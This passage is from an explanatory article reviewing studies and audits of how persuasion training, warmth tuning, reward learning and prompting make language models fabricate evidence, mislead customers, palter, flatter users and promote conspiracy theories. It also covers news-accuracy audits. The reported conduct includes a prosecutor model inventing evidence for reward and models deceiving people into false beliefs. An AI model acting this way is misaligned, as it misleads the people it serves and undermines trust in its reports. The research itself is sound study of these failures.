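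The sales test's pitches for a Garmin watch case fit this explanation. The untrained model didn't mention the material, the version trained by rejection fine-tuning praised "high-quality materials", and the text-feedback version advertised "soft and flexible silicone". A shopper would find the last pitch the most informative, but the product description didn't mention silicone.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, partly because El and Zou do not report how many numbers the posts contained in total. Suppose that untrained Qwen gave figures in 200 posts and invented some in 17 of them, while trained Qwen gave figures in 600 and invented some in 49. The share of posts with figures that contained invented ones would stay at about 8%, but readers would see nearly three times as many posts with false numbers. If both versions instead gave figures in 200 posts, training would have made the model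 less accurate. A developer could ask the model for fewer figures, which would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Some separate evidence suggests that popular text is more detailed. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments under climate videos. Its comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on random comments. Another version, called "Extreme", tended to include more detail and more intense rhetoric. The scores are based on similarity, not real likes, and a detailed comment can still be accurate.

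### Prosecutors with a fixed list of evidence

A stricter test of the explanation requires a complete list of what the model is allowed to claim. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 real trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial had a fixed set of evidence, which served as the list. One model played the prosecutor and made three arguments for conviction. Another played a juror and stated a probability of convicting after each argument.

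The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. The score was almost entirely the change in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format, and it included no check on whether the evidence was real.

When a juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, at first raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points. Meanwhile, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if it presented evidence that was not in the set. They counted distortions of real evidence separately, and those also increased.

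By the end of training, nearly every trial before a sceptical juror contained fabricated evidence, compared with 73% of trials before a juror who started at 50%. The trained models also fabricated more than the untrained versions in tasks outside the training, such as playing a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to see which tactics were associated with persuading a juror, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication and misrepresentation had some of the strongest associations. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, so models could earn the reward without inventing facts. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever successful tactics are easiest to discover.

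They also tested whether the prosecutor model could recognise its own fabrications. One came from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The researchers showed the model the evidence and asked whether claims like this were true, once outside the trial and once in the middle of its argument. The model sometimes correctly answered that a claim was false, which Wei and colleagues treat as deception, and sometimes accepted it, which they treat as hallucination.

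Training made the fabrications more obvious but also made the model worse at spotting them. The model made more mistakes when it had to answer in the middle of an argument. Teaching it to detect fabrications did not by itself reliably make its arguments more honest. The best balance of honesty and persuasion came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

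These results are stronger evidence than the news posts that rewarding persuasion can increase fabrication, because the changes are much larger. They share a weakness with El and Zou's results, since no human jurors took part. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both played the juror and searched the arguments for fabrications, so anything that model tends to miss could affect both measurements.

### When "unknown" disappoints the customer

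In both of those experiments, the model had a source to work from. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested what happens when the model lacks a fact the user wants. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth.

Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of product features that may be incomplete. For the cheapest product, they varied what the table contained about the feature the customer wanted. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that here rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

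The figures for Llama-3-8B show how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row covers cases where the assistant's table lacked the relevant information. The assistant admitted uncertainty in 62.3% of these cases before it was trained to satisfy customers, and in only 9.7% afterwards. The training also made it contradict the table more often, but unsupported claims increased more when the information was missing.

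Liang and colleagues tested whether this happened because training had left the model confused about the products. They asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and what the assistant told customers. The index is 0 when the claims follow the beliefs exactly or reverse them exactly, and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had lost track of it.

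Customers gave the trained assistant much higher ratings, although it often misled them about what they were buying. The researchers estimated how much different kinds of misleading statements reduced the value of customers' choices. Before training, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) did similar harm. After training, paltering did nearly twice as much harm as before, and more than unverified claims did.

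The same training has a smaller effect elsewhere than in the shop. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shop, but by only 4.2% on a set of political questions. Another model labelled these tactics. Its labels usually matched the majority of human raters, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

Liang and colleagues also found that a prompt can increase misleading statements without any training. When they added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, paltering (misleading with true statements) in Llama-3.3-70B's answers rose from 0% to 19%. Telling an assistant to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased unverified claims from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than a quarter. A campaigner who asks for a one-sided post creates a similar conflict between pleasing the campaigner and informing readers. Some developers build the audience's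 approval into a reward model, a program that scores drafts. Researchers have done this for political persuasion.

### Warmth and wrong answers

The prosecutors and shop assistants learned to win an argument or a good rating. A developer may instead want to change only a model's tone, assuming the facts will stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

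Researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but did not change significantly when the user expressed anger.

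The warm answers were shorter on average, at 734 characters against 877, so the errors did not come from writing more. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm style, rather than further training in general, caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the original answers, with no change of tone. Accuracy still fell on many tests. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it fell by 2, 5 and 14 points for the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models after this neutral training, and by 6, 9 and 5 points after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute most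 of the decline to a mismatch between long conversations and short test questions.

Tone may still explain part of their trivia results, since the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower than the neutral ones. An experiment that changed only the prompt also suggests that tone matters. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while a prompt that asked for warmth in emotional matters and directness in factual ones gave the best trivia score of all. The scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, so it may have penalised some correct answers in friendly wording. Together, the two studies suggest that a warm tone can reduce accuracy in some models, but they do not show how much of the loss comes from tone.

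Neither study counts the details that a model adds to an answer. In an example from the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the warm version of Qwen was asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in. It correctly answered Algeria, but added as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. Saint Laurent actually grew up in Algeria and moved to Paris as a teenager. A grader who checked only the country would mark the answer correct and miss the invented detail.

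### Emotional wording nobody asked for

Models can also make text more emotional without being told to. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

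The models increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%, while the students' revisions typically changed any category of emotional wording by less than 5%. These figures are based on a list of words with emotional associations, so they measure vocabulary, not how strongly a reader would react. The size of the shift varied between models, and Claude Haiku's revisions changed less when it had the expert's comments.

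In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. People who wrote without the model tended to argue from personal experience, while essays that the model had largely written used more statistical and logical arguments. This combination of emotional wording and statistics resembles the ferry post, which has a sympathetic nurse and 37 warnings. But the researchers measured the kinds of argument used, not whether the statistics had sources. A statistical argument may rest on a real survey, and a rewrite can add unsupported details without becoming more emotional.

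No published study appears to have varied emotional tone alone and counted the unsupported details that result. Researchers could ask one model for a calm post and an angry post about each of a set of news reports, then check every claim against the report. The posts would have to be the same length, since a longer post has more room for invention. The researchers would also need to count the supported claims, to learn whether an angry tone makes the model less accurate or just more specific.

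## What experiments on persuasion show about accuracy

El and Zou showed their news posts only to simulated readers and did not report how many claims the posts contained. Experiments on political persuasion have used real people and counted the claims, but in chatbot conversations rather than posts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025.

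In one set of experiments, 19 language models argued with adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model whose task was to persuade them toward one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

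The three experiments had 76,977 participants, representing 42,357 different people because some took part more than once. In more than 91,000 conversations, the models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims.

### The information prompt

For each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight instructions for the model. The basic prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from political campaigning, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The information prompt was to give lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

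The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Prompts to use moral appeals or draw out the listener's views did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques might work better for human persuaders, since people may find AI less empathic.

The information prompt also produced the highest information density, the number of checkable claims in a message or conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

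The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts must have caused the differences in persuasion. The role of the number of claims is less certain, because a prompt can also change other things about a conversation. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. In a broader analysis of every combination of model, training and prompt, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

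### More claims, and more of them wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues counted 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored them above 50 on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). But the information prompt lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models, even though it asked for high-quality facts. With this prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

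The researchers also looked at what happened when everything that increased persuasion came together. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive, given the language model, its training, its prompt and whether it had information about the participant. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The average for all conversations was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation is therefore roughly:

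- most persuasive conversations: 22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8
- average conversation: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different figures, an average of 22.1 claims per conversation and an average inaccuracy rate of 29.7%, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. Multiplying two averages gives only an estimate. If the conversations with the most claims also had the highest share of errors, the true numbers would be somewhat higher.

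El and Zou's news posts did not show whether audience training had made Qwen less accurate or only led it to give more numbers. In the political conversations, the number of claims and the error rate both rose. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, 3.6 of the 22.5 claims would have been inaccurate, already four times the average. The higher error rate accounts for the other 3.2 inaccurate claims.

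These figures include outdated and copied errors as well as fabricated specifics. The scores also depend on the model that did the checking. To test it, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. The correlation between the human and model scores was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. The model and the fact-checkers therefore mostly agreed about which messages were more accurate, but they might still put different shares of claims below 50, because a checker that scored everything 10 points too low would have the same correlation. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was less persuasive and more accurate than the March 2025 version.

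### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Models might persuade better because they say false things, or they might say more false things as a by-product of whatever makes them persuasive. Some comparisons in the experiments help distinguish these possibilities. The table gives differences in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 models, with a reward model choosing each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
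| Llama 3.1 models, after further training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to fabricate | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

In the first row, the model drafted 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In the second row, further training on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were, so persuasion and accuracy do not always move in opposite directions. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the differences in the third row come from OpenAI's post-training, which the company has not described in detail.

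Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood most directly. They told a model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The model made more inaccurate claims when told to fabricate but was no more persuasive, which suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of prompting a model to persuade rather than a cause of its persuasiveness.

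This is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction changed so little. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points is about half a claim. If a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, adding 0.6 points instead of 0.3, the change would add only 0.15 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

A second test used all the conditions in the three experiments. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion in any of the experiments. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also stressed that the research does not show that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

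False claims could still be as persuasive as true ones if participants cannot tell them apart. A model that has run out of real statistics could then continue to persuade people with invented ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers worked on the study, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* It suggests that models making more and more claims eventually "exhaust the supply of reliably accurate facts" and turn to weaker material. If so, the problem should be worse for recent news, where a model has few facts to begin with.

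The supply of facts cannot be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-4.5 is much larger and newer and presumably has more facts available. Supply also doesn't easily explain the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Researchers could test whether supply matters by comparing the accuracy of a model's first and last few claims in a conversation.

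Fabrication did seem to help the prosecutor model that Wei and colleagues trained. But that model had a fixed list of evidence, which it could add to only by inventing more, and the juror it tried to persuade was another model. Either difference could explain the contrast with the political conversations.

### Taking the facts away

If facts persuade people, a chatbot that avoids facts should be less persuasive. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

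*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an American experiment in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt their arguments to the participant's preferences. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points.

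In Canada and Poland, where the ordinary chatbots had about three times as much effect as in the United States, the researchers also tested chatbots that avoided facts and evidence. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*, this reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

The results for voting intention were less consistent. In Canada, an ordinary chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre increased the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, while one that avoided facts increased it by 2.5. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of chatbot for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in the first round of the Polish election.

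Withholding facts would prevent a chatbot from giving false ones, but it would also remove true information. A campaign would have little reason to do this because it would make the chatbot much less persuasive.

### Uneven accuracy between candidates

Lin and colleagues had told the chatbots to be truthful, and they also checked thousands of the chatbots' statements. Most were accurate, but across countries and models, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates than when supporting left-leaning ones.

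In the 404 Media article *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, suggested a reason. If inaccurate right-leaning claims are more common on the internet, models trained on internet text will learn that imbalance. The article adds that right-leaning members of the public and party elites tend to share more inaccurate information online than those on the left. If this explanation is right, the chatbots would have copied many of their errors from their training text rather than fabricated them.

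Another possible explanation is that the models had fewer accurate facts favouring one side on the issues participants raised, and ran out of them sooner. The fact-checking might also contribute to the gap, since an AI fact-checker relies on sources that may cover the two sides unevenly. The gap in accuracy does not by itself show which explanation is right. It concerns statements that particular models made in 2024 and 2025 about a few candidates, and it doesn't measure the honesty of those candidates or their voters.

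### Telling a model to use only the truth

In these election experiments, AI models still made some errors when instructed to be factual. Measuring the effect of such an instruction requires comparing results with and without it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a series of four studies with 3,996 American adults.

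Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then tried either to convince the participant that the theory was true or to debunk it.

The first three studies used GPT-4o. The first used a version retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The prompts in both studies allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study used the standard version with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate claims. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that were explicitly false.

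| GPT-4o version | False claims when promoting | Change in belief | False claims when debunking | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| standard, truth constraint | 5.9% | +4.6 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations despite its safeguards. One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

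People also rated the model more favourably when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for promotion and 3.8 for debunking, and they said that promotion told them more that was new to them. But debunking more often caused large changes in belief, with shifts of at least 40 points in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for promotion.

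The truth constraint cut the share of explicitly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% and reduced the increase in belief by about two-thirds, while debunking stayed about as effective. Conversations contained around 12 relevant, checkable claims each, so the number of false ones fell from almost three to fewer than one. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if a model from the company Perplexity, which could search the web, scored it below 40 out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues used a cutoff of 50, so the percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable.

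Part of the reduction in belief came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory. Under the truth constraint, it did not try to do so in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to. A review of 60 such conversations found that it often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these cases. When the model did promote the theory, belief rose by nearly 8 points, only 64% of the increase with the standard prompt. By these figures, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the overall reduction, and the model's failure to promote the theory explains the rest.

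The third prompt both removed the permission to invent evidence and added the truth constraint, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A request for an angry post about a fire doesn't give the model permission to invent anything, so adding a truth constraint to it might achieve less. The researchers also recruited participants separately for each study, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The steady effect of debunking makes it less likely that a difference between the samples caused the result.

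### Misleading with accurate claims

The model still raised belief in the theories under the truth constraint, although the researchers' fact-checks classed 91% of them as false and only 2% as true. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. Rand made a similar point about the election research, telling AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

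Costello and colleagues also analyzed the quarter of conversations in which the promoting model's claims were most accurate. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points in these conversations, compared with 11.9 overall. This fits the by-product explanation, because the model was persuasive with or without many false claims.

The effect of the truth constraint is harder to reconcile with that explanation. The constrained model lost about a third of its persuasive effect when it argued for the theory, so the freedom to invent seems to have helped. Perhaps the topic matters, since real statistics exist on both sides of most political questions and a model can make a strong case without inventing any. A false conspiracy theory has less true evidence in its favour, so a model that has to stick to the truth may be left with a weak argument. The ferry post's claim that managers ignored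 safety warnings is closer to the conspiracy theory, because nothing in the agency report supports it.

### Corrections

After the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before any conversation with a model. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure of the theory about chemicals from aircraft ended up 10% sure.

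The correction came immediately, reached everyone who had been misled, and addressed the exact claims each person had read. A news outlet that corrects an article the next day has none of these advantages. The results show that people were willing to give up the new beliefs, but probably overstate what an ordinary correction would achieve.

### Four models with permission to invent

The fourth study replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models available at the time, all with their normal safeguards. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the results mainly show how much developers' choices can matter. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers asked the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

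| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Although it had no truth constraint, it behaved much like GPT-4o did with one. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers can build this kind of protection into a powerful model, but that powerful models don't come with safeguards by default.

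Among the other three models, a higher share of false claims did not go with greater persuasion. Claude made proportionally far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini raised belief less partly because it did not argue for the theory in some conversations.

The percentages also come from prompts that invited the models to lie, so they don't measure how often the same models would invent a detail for someone who wanted an accurate post.

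### From conversations to posts about news

In a conversation, a model has several chances to add facts and answer objections, which it doesn't have in a single post. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the difference by having some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Messages from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and those from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by about 3 and 3.6 points more, respectively, so most of the persuasive effect was present without a conversation. However, the accuracy figures come from the conversations, and a 200-word message has room for far fewer than 22 claims.

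In the fourth conspiracy study, each participant wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after talking to the model, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted someone as willing to post if the rating was above 50.

Debunking affected people's willingness to post about the theory much more than promotion did. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It showed no clear change with Gemini and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. When only conversations in which the model followed its instructions are counted, debunking shifted willingness to post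 about three times as much as promotion did.

Many people therefore came to believe a theory more strongly without becoming willing to support it in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading something false can damage their reputation. That caution may be weaker for news. Someone who posts that a conspiracy theory is true knows others will object, but a post about a fire that really happened doesn't look risky, even if the number of safety warnings in it is invented. The study also used mock posts, which nobody published, and scored them on which side they took, not on whether they repeated the model's false claims.

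All three research projects took place in artificial conditions. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. People scrolling past an angry post, by contrast, may look at it for a few seconds and not know that a model wrote it.

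The topics also differ from breaking news. Policies, candidates and well-known conspiracy theories have a large written record that a model can draw true facts from and a fact-checker can check claims against. Costello and colleagues chose Perplexity's model as their checker because Lin and colleagues had found that it agreed closely with human fact-checkers. That agreement may not hold for an event a few hours old. A checker that searched for the ferry fire would find the agency report, which has no information about safety warnings, and would still have to score the claim about 37 of them from 0 to 100.

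## What audits and documented cases show

In the persuasion experiments, researchers wrote the prompts, and some prompts allowed the model to invent evidence. Audits come closer to everyday use because testers ask ordinary questions about the news, often using publicly available products. But testers usually ask for information, so audits measure how often chatbots get the news wrong when they aren't asked to persuade anyone.

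An audit's headline figure can also combine different faults. Suppose three chatbots answer questions about the ferry terminal fire. The first makes up a quotation from the fire chief. The second correctly reports that at least 12 people went to hospital, but links to a page about a different fire. The third repeats an arson rumour from a website. The audit could count all three answers as failures, though only the made-up quotation is a fabricated specific.

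### The EBU and BBC audit

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

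Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether each answer separated opinion from fact, and on whether it added a point of view that the cited source didn't contain. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

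Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. An assistant could fail on sourcing even if its claim was true, either by giving no links or by linking to a page that didn't support the claim. Accuracy issues affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
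| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, Gemini had significant issues about twice as often as the next-worst assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. The four assistants were similar in accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

Even the 20% for accuracy includes outdated information, which was one of the most common problems, so it doesn't measure fabrication alone. In May 2025, for example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April. The toolkit separates fabricated facts from outdated ones and from misreported sources, but it gives only an example or two of each and doesn't count how often each occurred.

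The results for direct quotations are a closer measure of fabrication. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with it, and the rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. That is about 126 answers, or roughly one in 20 of all those rated. Some of these quotations appeared to be entirely invented, while others were real remarks that the assistant had reworded or attributed to the wrong person.

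The question about the Myanmar earthquake was among the hardest. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. A wrong death toll may therefore have come from an earlier report that was correct at the time, like the first counts from the Spanish train collision.

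The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions they were asked, a total that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini would not give a simple "we don't know" and instead "tries to fill the gap with explanation".

The BBC ran an earlier, smaller study with answers from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among the answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance, since the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers.

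The raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their reporting differently, so they had some interest in the outcome. They also knew their own coverage well, which made them good judges of whether an answer matched it. The EBU doesn't appear to have published a repeat in 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models behind those figures.

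### Questions about the same day's news

A newer audit, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), tested six chatbots on details that models are liable to invent, such as exact figures, named sources and locations. On 14 days in February 2026, Stanford researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. Each chatbot answered 2,100 questions, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

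These scores suggest that chatbots with web search are good at finding recent news. But a chatbot that picks its answer from a list can't invent a figure. When the researchers asked for open-ended answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

The researchers had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant enough article. In another 32.7%, it had found an article on the same subject with different facts and used that. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners were Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered 10%. The 10% came from a source, so it was not a fabricated specific. Such substitutions help explain why accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi news and at least 88.9% for the other five services.

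When a chatbot did find the right article, it almost always gave the right answer, so source drift seems to be a small problem for short factual questions. The audit did not test persuasive posts based on the same articles, where a model has more room to depart from the source.

Accuracy fell much further when the question contained a mistake. For four days, the researchers changed one fact in each question about American and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes noticed the mistake and still answered wrongly.

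Someone who half remembers a news report could easily make this kind of mistake. If a user asks for a post about "the 20 people in hospital" after the ferry fire, the model may build the post around that number. A reader would see the same false figure whether the user or the model supplied it.

### Falsehoods that chatbots repeat

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already spreading online. It sorts the replies by whether they repeat the claim, debunk it or don't answer. The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

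| Edition | Repeated the claim | Debunked it | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 65% | 0% |

The first and last rows support NewsGuard's headline that the rate nearly doubled in a year, but the chatbots answered only 69% of the time in August 2024. About 26% of those answers repeated a false claim, compared with 35% a year later. The chatbots also debunked more claims in the later audit. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a "fail rate" that counts a refusal as a failure, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much harm a refusal does, the same question Kalai and colleagues raised about scoring "I don't know".

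NewsGuard attributes the change mainly to web search. Chatbots that once mentioned their training cutoff or refused a sensitive question began searching online for answers, and they often treated unreliable sites as credible. Some of those sites belong to networks that publish propaganda in the hope that chatbots will use it.

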